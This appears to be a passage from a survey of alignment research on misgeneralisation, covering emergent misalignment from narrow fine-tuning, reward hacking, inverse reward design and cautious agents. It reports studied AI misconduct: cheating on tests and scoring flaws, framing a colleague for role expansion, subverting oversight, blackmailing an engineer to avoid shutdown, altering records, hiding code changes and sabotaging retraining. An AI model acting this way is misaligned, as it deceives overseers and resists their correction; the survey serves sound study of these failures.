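These training examples were deliberately bad, so the training signal was wrong on the training inputs, and it left behaviour on nearly all other inputs unspecified. A model that wrote flawed code but otherwise behaved well would seem to fit the same examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a model by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that matched the usual training loss and stayed better aligned on other questions. The bias towards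 broad misconduct seems more consistent than BERT's generalisation, which varied widely with small random changes.

Much of that bias probably comes from earlier training. Zhang and colleagues could predict a model's alignment scores on individual questions after the narrow training from its internal activity on the same questions beforehand. Betley and colleagues cite work that found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated requests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly proposes that the model already represents a malicious character, and that a small change making this character more prominent fits the narrow examples and affects everything else too. The effect also appears in models without safety training, so it can't depend solely on that stage.

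Sometimes the training outputs don't even look bad. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes models trained on number sequences that a misaligned model wrote. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment.

### How reliable the effect is

Several other kinds of narrow training have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) took models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice and tested them on 168 prompts from outside those fields. The models gave misaligned answers 27 to 35 percent of the time.

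But many models don't show this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result with GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein always compared a model with a copy trained on secure code, because any further training can weaken a model's good behaviour somewhat.

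Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the improvement at the trained task. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about stopping early, because their 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at the coding task after signs of misalignment had begun to grow. The two teams used different models and measures, so stopping early may work for some models and not others.

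*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how deep the change goes. It reproduced the misalignment but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that tests of only the finished model can confuse behaviour it already had with behaviour that the narrow training caused. Researchers still dispute why training on narrow data sometimes changes behaviour so broadly, but the evidence shows that it can happen in some widely used models. Good results on the trained task are therefore a poor guarantee of good conduct elsewhere.

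### Rewards that pay for cheating

The insecure-code experiments trained models on example answers, not rewards. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) showed a similar effect in reinforcement learning. The models learned reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. They passed the tests for coding tasks without solving the problems. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and attempt to subvert oversight.

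Three groups have since tried similar training on openly available models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reproduced the study at the UK AI Security Institute with models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Jose and Stastny used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. All three groups got models to cheat, but the wider effects differed.

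| Experiment | How models found out about the flaws | Wider misconduct after learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Hints in the prompt, invented documents, or both | Present but inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Hints in the prompt, with invented documents in some runs | A clear increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Their own trial and error | Almost none |

In one test that Golechha and colleagues used, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, identical except for the random seed, framed the colleague 65 and 39 percent of the time. On three other tests, the same models misbehaved in 2.5 to 10 percent of cases. Control runs without any opportunity to cheat also became slightly more prone to misconduct, so the evidence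 for this model is weaker than it appears from the first two rates.

Jose and Stastny gave their model 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the reward favoured cheating over a correct solution. Misconduct rose only in the runs that learned to cheat. They also trained a model first on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. This model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, so its stated opinions were a poor guide to how it would generalise. Inoculation prompting, which describes cheating as acceptable in the prompts used during reward training, did prevent the wider misconduct.

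Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks, and their models also learned to cheat on some unfamiliar ones. Yet the models showed almost no misconduct on the six tests from Anthropic's study, apart from one that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. Both models became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They also suggest that the invented documents in other studies may have encouraged models to associate cheating with a malicious character. But nearly all their tasks involved software, and they can't rule out that longer or better training would have changed the result.

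The reward functions in all these experiments wrongly rewarded cheating on the training tasks, but they did not score framing colleagues or undermining oversight. Correcting the training rewards can prevent this wider misconduct even if no one scores those other situations. When Jose and Stastny repaired the flaws in the coding tasks for their control runs, the models neither learned to cheat nor became similarly misaligned.

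Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built mathematical tasks in which a model could either solve the problem or tamper with the check on its answer. Models learned to cheat when as little as 1 percent of the example answers they were trained on involved cheating. Reinforcement learning afterwards made the cheating more common and spread it beyond the original kind of task.

### Learning what the grader wants

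A model could also learn to pursue whatever it thinks the grader rewards, like the reward-seekers that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares such a model to the agent that learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

One method creates two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about what graders and OpenAI's leadership prefer. One copy is given invented documents in which graders prefer one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy is given documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code in the style it believes graders prefer, the size of the difference between the copies measures how far the model favours the grader over the developer.

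Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, all before any safety training. The difference in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while preferences between other authorities changed little. The late-stage model's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but needed it to finish its task. Whether it kept the promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or task completion.

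The researchers also tested two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, based on GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5. On one coding-style test, the hacking version of GPT-OSS-120b favoured the grader by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The increase for Kimi K2.5 was much smaller. A model can therefore come to favour graders more strongly without showing the malicious behaviour seen in the insecure-code experiments.

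In the o3 run, the bias shifted towards the scoring process. This could be a problem even if every training score were correct, because a model that is honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded may behave differently where nobody is grading. However, these results come from intermediate stages of one run and don't show how the finished product behaves.

### Good conduct on untrained tasks

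Generalisation often helps developers. OpenAI's InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its training with human feedback. OpenAI therefore didn't have to score every language separately. But InstructGPT also gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues cite a conjecture that this was goal misgeneralisation, in which the model had learned to be helpful in general although its developers wanted it to be helpful only within limits.

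In recent experiments, some good conduct survived training on something else. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit requests for harmful help. The insecure-code examples contained no such requests, so the refusals must have carried over from earlier training. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so readily, but they didn't show the broad misconduct of the insecure-code models. Good conduct evidently isn't a single trait that a model keeps or loses as a whole.

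Instructions can also limit how far learned cheating carries over to new inputs. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained models on one set of exploits for coding tests and then gave them new tests. Qwen models became significantly better at exploiting the new tests only when the user explicitly asked them to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not anyone asked. Both families had similar training on the exploits, so the difference probably came from what the models were like beforehand.

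Narrow training on good behaviour has produced less dramatic results than narrow training on bad behaviour, partly because of how researchers measure it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the main test questions, so good training could not have improved its score. Improvement can be measured when a model starts out misaligned. Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training on a fairly small number of harmless examples notably reduced the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused, even when the harmless examples came from a different narrow field.

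*An Emergent Mirage* also found that a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, though that speed depended partly on superficial properties of the data. After the researchers evened out these properties while preserving the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Good conduct spread from a few examples in these experiments, but further bad examples could undo it.

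Broader training in good conduct seems to help more. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, diverse safety training with human feedback was one of three measures that worked in Anthropic's study of reward hacking. One of the models Golechha and colleagues trained, GPT-OSS-120b, became significantly less misaligned after learning to cheat in one version of their experiment. They found this surprising, and it may not be typical.

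Other researchers have tried to establish good conduct earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, influences whether a model will be aligned, and that models tend to revert to tendencies they learned then. The evidence that this protects models is mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, which added material about alignment between the initial training and the later stages. The benefits often didn't survive further training, and they didn't carry over to more realistic tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes another study, which compared models with four different mixtures of early training data. Even the model that behaved best at the start became misaligned after narrow training.

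## Treating the written reward as evidence and acting with caution

Developers can't write a reward function that is right for situations they never considered. Some researchers therefore try to build systems that treat the reward function as evidence about what their designers want, and act carefully where that evidence is weak.

### Inverse reward design

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, and her training maps contain none, but the robot later comes across some.

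The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward function that leads to good behaviour on the training maps, as judged by the true reward. It then works backwards to the true rewards that would have made her choice sensible:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β × V(w, w̃)) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the reward function Alice wrote, w is a candidate for the true one, and P(w) is the prior probability of w. V(w, w̃) is the reward, measured by w, that a robot following w̃ collects on the training maps. Z(w) is the sum of e^(β × V(w, w′)) over every reward function w′ Alice could have written. A larger β means Alice is better at choosing, and at β = 0 her choice carries no information.

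Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for each cell of dirt it crosses. Alice can set the penalty for a grass cell at 1 or 3. On the training map, the robot can reach the target over six cells of dirt or four cells of grass. It would take the grass route if the grass penalty were 1 and the dirt route if it were 3, and Alice writes 3 in the reward function.

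If the true penalty for grass is 3, the dirt route is worth 4 and the grass route −2. With β = 1, the probability that Alice writes 3 is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁻²), or 99.8 percent. If the true penalty is 1, the grass route is worth 6, and the probability that she writes 3 is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁶), or 12 percent. If the two penalties were equally likely beforehand, seeing Alice write 3 raises the probability that the true penalty is 3 from 50 to 89 percent.

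Suppose the prior also gives equal probability to a cell of lava being worth −20, 0 or 20. Neither training route crosses lava, so its value affects neither V nor Z. The three values therefore remain equally likely, whatever number Alice wrote for lava.

### Going round the lava

On a new map, the robot can take a shortcut over two cells of dirt and one of lava, or a detour over seven cells of dirt. Alice's reward function gives lava a value of 0. A robot that follows it literally expects a reward of 8 from the shortcut and 3 from the detour, so it drives into the lava.

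| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −12 | 8 | 28 | 8 | −12 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that maximises the average reward over the candidates also takes the shortcut, because lava is worth 0 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which chooses the route with the best worst case and so takes the detour. They acknowledge as a limitation that this planner would also go round a pot of gold that Alice had forgotten to mention.

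Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the planner scored each route by its advantage over the shortcut. The shortcut would then score 0 under every candidate and the detour 15, −5 or −25, so the robot would still drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If the starting position always counts as 0, the robot tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly. Comparing routes with typical behaviour on the training maps worked best in their tests, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

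"Inverse Reward Design" reports experiments on small grid maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In another, it had two sensors whose readings matched on all the training terrain, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

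A harder version had no lava indicator. Each terrain type produced noisy readings of 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 readings from dirt, grass and targets. Inverse reward design still helped, because rewards that penalised lava's unusual readings fitted the training maps as well as the written reward did. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, partly because it could mistake lava for a target.

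The method also works with several written rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write a separate reward function for each environment, and the method treats each one as evidence about a single true reward.

Inverse reward design suits a robot that still uses a reward function to plan its route after training. For a language model, developers usually have to add caution in other ways, such as by scoring its responses more cautiously or getting it to stop and ask.

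### Pessimistic scores

One way to make a reward model cautious is to train several and lower the score when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula covers the common ways of doing this:

cautious score = −c × ln(average of e^(−r/c)),

where r is each model's score and a smaller c means more caution. Suppose a coding assistant hides an error message, and eight of ten reward models give the answer 1 while two give it −1. The plain average is 0.6. The cautious score is 0.18 at c = 1 and −0.84 at c = 0.1, and it approaches the lowest score, −1, as c shrinks further. But if all ten models make the same mistake and give the answer 1, the cautious score is 1 for every c. Hahami and colleagues cite evidence that such groups of models can indeed share failures.

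In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead penalise responses that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. In a best-of-N test with 512 responses to each school mathematics problem, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5 to 81.1 percent.

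They also tested the same small network, trained only on mathematics, on reasoning tasks from other fields. Choosing by the reward model alone gave an accuracy of 1.7 percent, and adding the penalty raised this to 11 percent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual response gave 22.1 percent, so using the reward model lowered accuracy on these tasks even with the penalty.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on a fixed data set, which keeps a model close to its starting point, can amplify reward hacking when the model is later trained on fresh responses. Developers often assume that conservative training makes this later stage safer.

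### Asking for help or stopping

Pessimism can also cover uncertainty about how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that ranks possible models of the world by probability. An agent that is "95 percent pessimistic" takes models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds 95 percent, then plans for the worst of them. If the models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, it plans for the worst of the first three and ignores the fourth, even if the fourth predicts a catastrophe. A 99 percent pessimistic agent would include the fourth.

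The agent lets a mentor act when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the agent defers less and less often. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable in general.

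In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If it later finds a vase in the way, its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Plaut argues that no amount of training can cover every such case and that people can't watch every action, so the robot should recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask.

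Without help, even a perfect learner may have to risk a permanent loss to find out which action is best. Suppose one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that an agent with a mentor can avoid this problem. Over time, both its average loss compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help fall towards zero. The proof assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, but less reliably as the similarity decreases.

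Plaut's agenda also describes a result for agents that have no mentor but can abstain by switching to a safe fallback. It assumes that the reward for acting can't drop suddenly as situations become less familiar. If acting earns 1 in a familiar situation and the reward falls by at most 0.5 for each unit of distance from it, then acting can't do harm within two units. The agent can explore there first and see how well its behaviour carries over to less familiar situations.

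Plaut and colleagues told 12 language models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsing, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut notes that a general reminder about safety might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

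Models often fail to stop in time without such an instruction. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that a model should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 scored below 50 percent. Some models took an irreversible step before detecting the problem. For example, a model might cancel a customer's flight and only then find that it can't make the new booking. Models that were better at completing the tasks weren't consistently better at stopping when they should.

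### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines two measures of success for a system that can abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 16 wrong has a coverage of 80 percent and a selective risk of 2 percent. Both figures apply only to the mix of inputs on which they were measured. If the mix changes and the system doesn't recognise the new inputs as unfamiliar, its coverage may stay the same while its selective risk rises.

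Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand wall and ignores the coin could recognize unfamiliar inputs. They let it ask an expert for help when it was uncertain which action to take. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall. They also tried a standard detector of unusual images. None of these methods beat asking at random.

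To find out why, they trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The controller that received the screen image had the agent ask 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that received only the agent's internal activity had it ask less often when the coin was visible (6.1 percent of the time) than when it wasn't (13.4 percent), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably doesn't represent the coin at all, so a misplaced coin doesn't register as new.

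Plaut reports a later version of the experiment in which one of the best methods was to ask for help with a fixed probability at every step, which made requests likely on levels that took a long time. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many common detectors measure uncertainty, or distance from the training data in a network's internal features, and that neither is the same as being out of distribution. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurred cat and confident that a fox is a dog. The researchers find that larger models and more data don't fix this mismatch.

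Detecting unfamiliar inputs has its own no free lunch theorem. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that if the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrarily complicated, no fixed number of training examples guarantees accurate detection. An input missing from the training data might be an ordinary one that didn't come up or a truly new one, and the data alone can't show which. Detection becomes possible under further assumptions, for example that unfamiliar inputs lie at least a certain distance from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have such properties.

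### What caution has to assume

Inverse reward design needs similar assumptions. The robot in the worked example avoids the lava only if some remaining candidate reward function assigns lava a value below −5, since otherwise even the worst case of the shortcut is at least as good as the detour. If the prior allowed only values between −2 and 2, the robot would drive into the lava. Alice never thought about lava, so whoever chose the prior has to set the limits on its value.

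The features matter as much as the prior. Suppose the robot sees only colours, its candidate rewards are linear functions of colour, and lava's colour is exactly halfway between those of dirt and the target. Every candidate that gives dirt −1 and the target 10 must then give lava 4.5, so the planner won't treat lava as risky. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about encoding terrain as colours. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) doesn't require the true reward to be linear, but it still needs a prior.

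A very broad prior causes the opposite problem. If every reward function that fits the training data remains a candidate, then for any action in a new situation, including doing nothing, at least one candidate assigns a very low reward. Treating inaction as safe is an assumption, and a poor one for a self-driving car that stops in a fast lane.

Even a moderate rule for caution can stop a system too often. Suppose an assistant asks for help whenever any of 100 features of a request is new, and each feature independently has a 1 percent chance of being new. It would ask for help on about 63 percent of requests.

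Defenders reply that requests for help become rarer as the system learns. The proof by Plaut and colleagues supports this, but progress can be very slow. Their bound on average loss falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions along which situations can differ. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. A good measure of similarity could keep n small, but the agent must first obtain one. Plaut replies that the agent doesn't need an explicit measure if it can recognise unfamiliar situations, and says it is an open question whether existing detectors do this.

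Plaut also argues that developers shouldn't deploy systems in high-stakes settings unless people can supervise them at least partly. Frequent questions may be acceptable from a surgical robot. With a coding assistant, it's easier to weigh the disruption of questions against the damage the assistant could do, and the assistant can still do reversible work while it waits for an answer.

Another objection is that a misaligned system could hide its uncertainty and never ask. Plaut accepts this, but intends the approach to be part of training, not a way to catch systems that are already misaligned. A system that is uncertain about its own objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it pursue that objective. But training has to produce this uncertainty. A system could instead learn to ask whenever asking earns reward in training, and still fail to ask on new inputs.

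## Scoring more situations and continuing after deployment

Caution works only if a system recognises that a situation is unfamiliar. Developers can also make fewer situations unfamiliar by scoring more kinds of input before release, and by continuing to score and retrain after release so that new inputs become training inputs.

### Widening the training set

Language models get most of their training in good conduct from conversations and small tasks. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Herd (2026) suggests adding a small share of generated scenarios about much larger decisions. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model encounters a strong argument that its real goal differs from the one in its instructions.

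Herd, who once worked on networks that recognise objects, uses forks to explain how new inputs can differ from old ones. If the training pictures show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between familiar examples. A six-tined fork is familiar in material and shape but outside the training range in one respect that matters, the number of tines. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is unfamiliar in several ways. Developers can widen training by varying both things that should affect the answer, such as the kind of decision, and things that shouldn't, such as the wording of a request.

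A commenter doubted that anyone can identify these dimensions for text, and pointed out that widening the range spreads the examples thinly. If situations vary in 20 independent ways and developers double the range of each, the space to cover becomes 2^20, or about a million, times larger. Herd agreed that nobody knows the dimensions well. A model may represent "honesty when someone can check" separately from honesty in general, and training could strengthen only the first.

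Another commenter said that Anthropic had already tried much the same thing with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model had become better at recognising tests, a side effect that Mallen and Shlegeris also suspected. Herd called this bad news and suggested that the examples had been too few and too similar in form. The proposal was meant to work only alongside other methods.

### How much variety is needed

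Extra training situations help most when the intended goal and a substitute goal lead to different behaviour in them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such situations have to be in training. One of its games resembles Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. The player is a mouse, and the cheese is usually in the top left corner.

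Suppose the reward in each maze is between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't. If the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of the training mazes, the average loss is at most α, so training can stop at this policy whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if ε is 0.01, training may still produce a mouse that always runs to the corner even after the cheese is moved in 1 percent of the mazes.

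The alternative is to have a second program search for mazes where the policy has high regret and train the policy on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the search gives it more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Some policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has a regret of at most ε in every maze, even if the mix of mazes later changes. This guarantee covers only mazes that the search can reach, and it requires the reward to be correct in all of them.

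When levels were selected at random, the agents needed informative levels to make up about 10 percent of training in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third. The search methods usually needed fewer. The best of them worked even when only one training level in 100,000 was informative, but it relied on calculating the highest possible reward exactly. A version that estimated this reward from past scores did worse than random selection in a game with keys and chests, because agents rarely got high scores by chance in the informative levels. When there were no informative levels, a search succeeded only if it could create them by editing other levels.

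In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's language models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 very similar scenarios with acceptable responses, which reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Better-reasoned responses and a larger data set of about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) reduced it to about 1 percent.

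Training worked equally well with just 3 million tokens of different conversations, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. The kind of situation was only part of the cause. Claude had also rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, and without that step the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

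Nearly all of the earlier training against harmful behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues also tried a simpler way to add variety, including descriptions of tools that the tasks didn't require and varying the background instructions, and misconduct in the dilemmas fell substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. In a follow-up in summer 2026, Anthropic explored a wide range of simulated workplaces and found other failures, such as agents altering records or hiding a change to code.

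In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model write and grade its own training tasks, starting from 935 scenarios. The tasks came in pairs that differed in one fact that changed the right response, such as whether anyone had authorised an action. Although all the tasks were single-turn conversations, misconduct on a set of dilemmas for an email agent fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent after training.

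They also varied how many times they tried to write a task pair from each scenario. Misconduct fell to 9.8 percent with one attempt and 1.1 percent with two, but was 3.3 percent with four and 3.8 percent with eight. Further variations on the same scenarios seem to add little. The number of scenarios stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't test whether more scenarios would have helped.

Safe behaviour may be harder to generalise than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, on tasks that included flying a simulated drone and handling customer records. Agents imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably less accurately than the unsafe one.

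The drone example suggests why. Moving the target by a metre barely changes the route if the drone flies straight there, but if it has to avoid a restricted area, the same move can switch the best route from one side of the area to the other. Slutzky and colleagues prove a related result for a simple class of control problems, where protection against disturbances can make the best controller far more sensitive to changes in the task. They conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough. This is compatible with the fall in misconduct in the dilemmas, because their study measured how closely an agent copied its teacher, not how often it did harm.

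More diverse training data doesn't reliably improve monitoring either. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) examines guard models, which read conversations and flag misconduct. Diverse data consistently helped them detect scheming, but it made no difference or made detection worse for some other kinds of failure.

### What a clean test can show

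Suppose a policy fails on a share p of inputs, and developers test it on n inputs drawn independently from the same mix. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and n is three million, this is

(1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ e^−3 ≈ 0.05.

About three million trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million. In general, the number of trials needed without a failure is about three divided by the failure rate, so 1,000 such trials support only the claim, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. If one trial fails, the developers need about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same conclusion. If they retrain the policy to fix that failure, they must test the new policy from the start on fresh inputs.

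Running three million short prompts is affordable. An agent that takes an hour over each task would need about 340 years of running time, though many copies could share the work. The trials also have to be independent. If failures depend mainly on the scenario, three million variations on 3,000 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 3,000 trials. Reviewers must also notice the failures, and if they catch only half of them, the developers need six million trials.

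The result holds only for the mix of inputs in the test. Suppose the coding assistant deletes a customer's files whenever a backup has failed, and failed backups come up in one in ten million test inputs. Three million trials then have a 74 percent chance of including no failed backups. It is still correct that failures are rarer than one in a million on the test mix. But if failed backups come up in one in 1,000 requests during real use, the assistant will fail 1,000 times as often as that limit. A deliberate search is more likely to find this case, but a search that finds nothing doesn't provide a failure rate, because its inputs aren't a sample of the requests customers will make.

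### Continuing to score during use

Once the assistant is in use, developers can score what it does with failed backups and retrain it. But the assistant has to act on the first such request before anyone can score the result. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes when this delay is tolerable. A situation is low-stakes if little harm can come from any single decision, or from all the decisions made in the time developers need to collect new data and retrain. This condition applies to all the world's AI systems together, so they must be unable to seize resources or corrupt their own training before retraining changes their behaviour.

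Under this condition, developers only need to care about average performance. A new kind of input may cause mistakes for a while, but each does little harm, and retraining reduces them. Developers don't have to anticipate every tricky decision, because they can train on the ones that come up.

Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before a score can influence the policy, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant multiple of

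ρ × k × √T.

Suppose each decision can cost at most $10 and the delay is 1,000 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound for 100 million decisions is $100 million, or $1 per decision. For 10 billion decisions it is $1 billion, or ten cents per decision. The bound per decision falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows, even though the total bound keeps rising.

Christiano's argument assigns each decision the loss it would cause if the system behaved well from then on. These per-decision losses add up to the total loss, so developers can use them as the training signal. Standard theorems then give the √T bound if the training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. The training losses of neural networks aren't convex, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them. Developers also can't measure the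 per-decision losses exactly, since some effects take years to appear.

If one mistake is irreversible, ρ is enormous and the bound guarantees nothing useful. A system that fails once in a million decisions has an excellent average, but it has a 95 percent chance of failing at least once in three million decisions. If the failure is a badly worded email, the developers can correct it in the next round of training, but they can't do that if the system disables its own retraining.

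Low stakes don't rule out disaster either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still make things steadily worse if people didn't understand the steps well enough to score them correctly.

### How quickly goals respond to feedback

The value of continued feedback also depends on how readily it changes a system's goals. In the last framing of *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo considers systems that keep learning in deployment. Very capable systems may need few examples to learn something new, so a little feedback might be enough to stop misbehaviour. But a system might learn from a penalty that people tend to catch this kind of behaviour, and keep the goal behind it. People also learn quickly, yet they hold on to some goals, such as survival, despite much discouragement.

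Ngo treats this as a spectrum, on which a goal might take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 training steps to change. If a goal takes 1,000 corrections to change and a system can do irreparable harm after 100 bad decisions, good feedback comes too late to prevent it. One commenter expected feedback to be useless at the most dangerous moments, because a system could sabotage its own training to avoid being changed.

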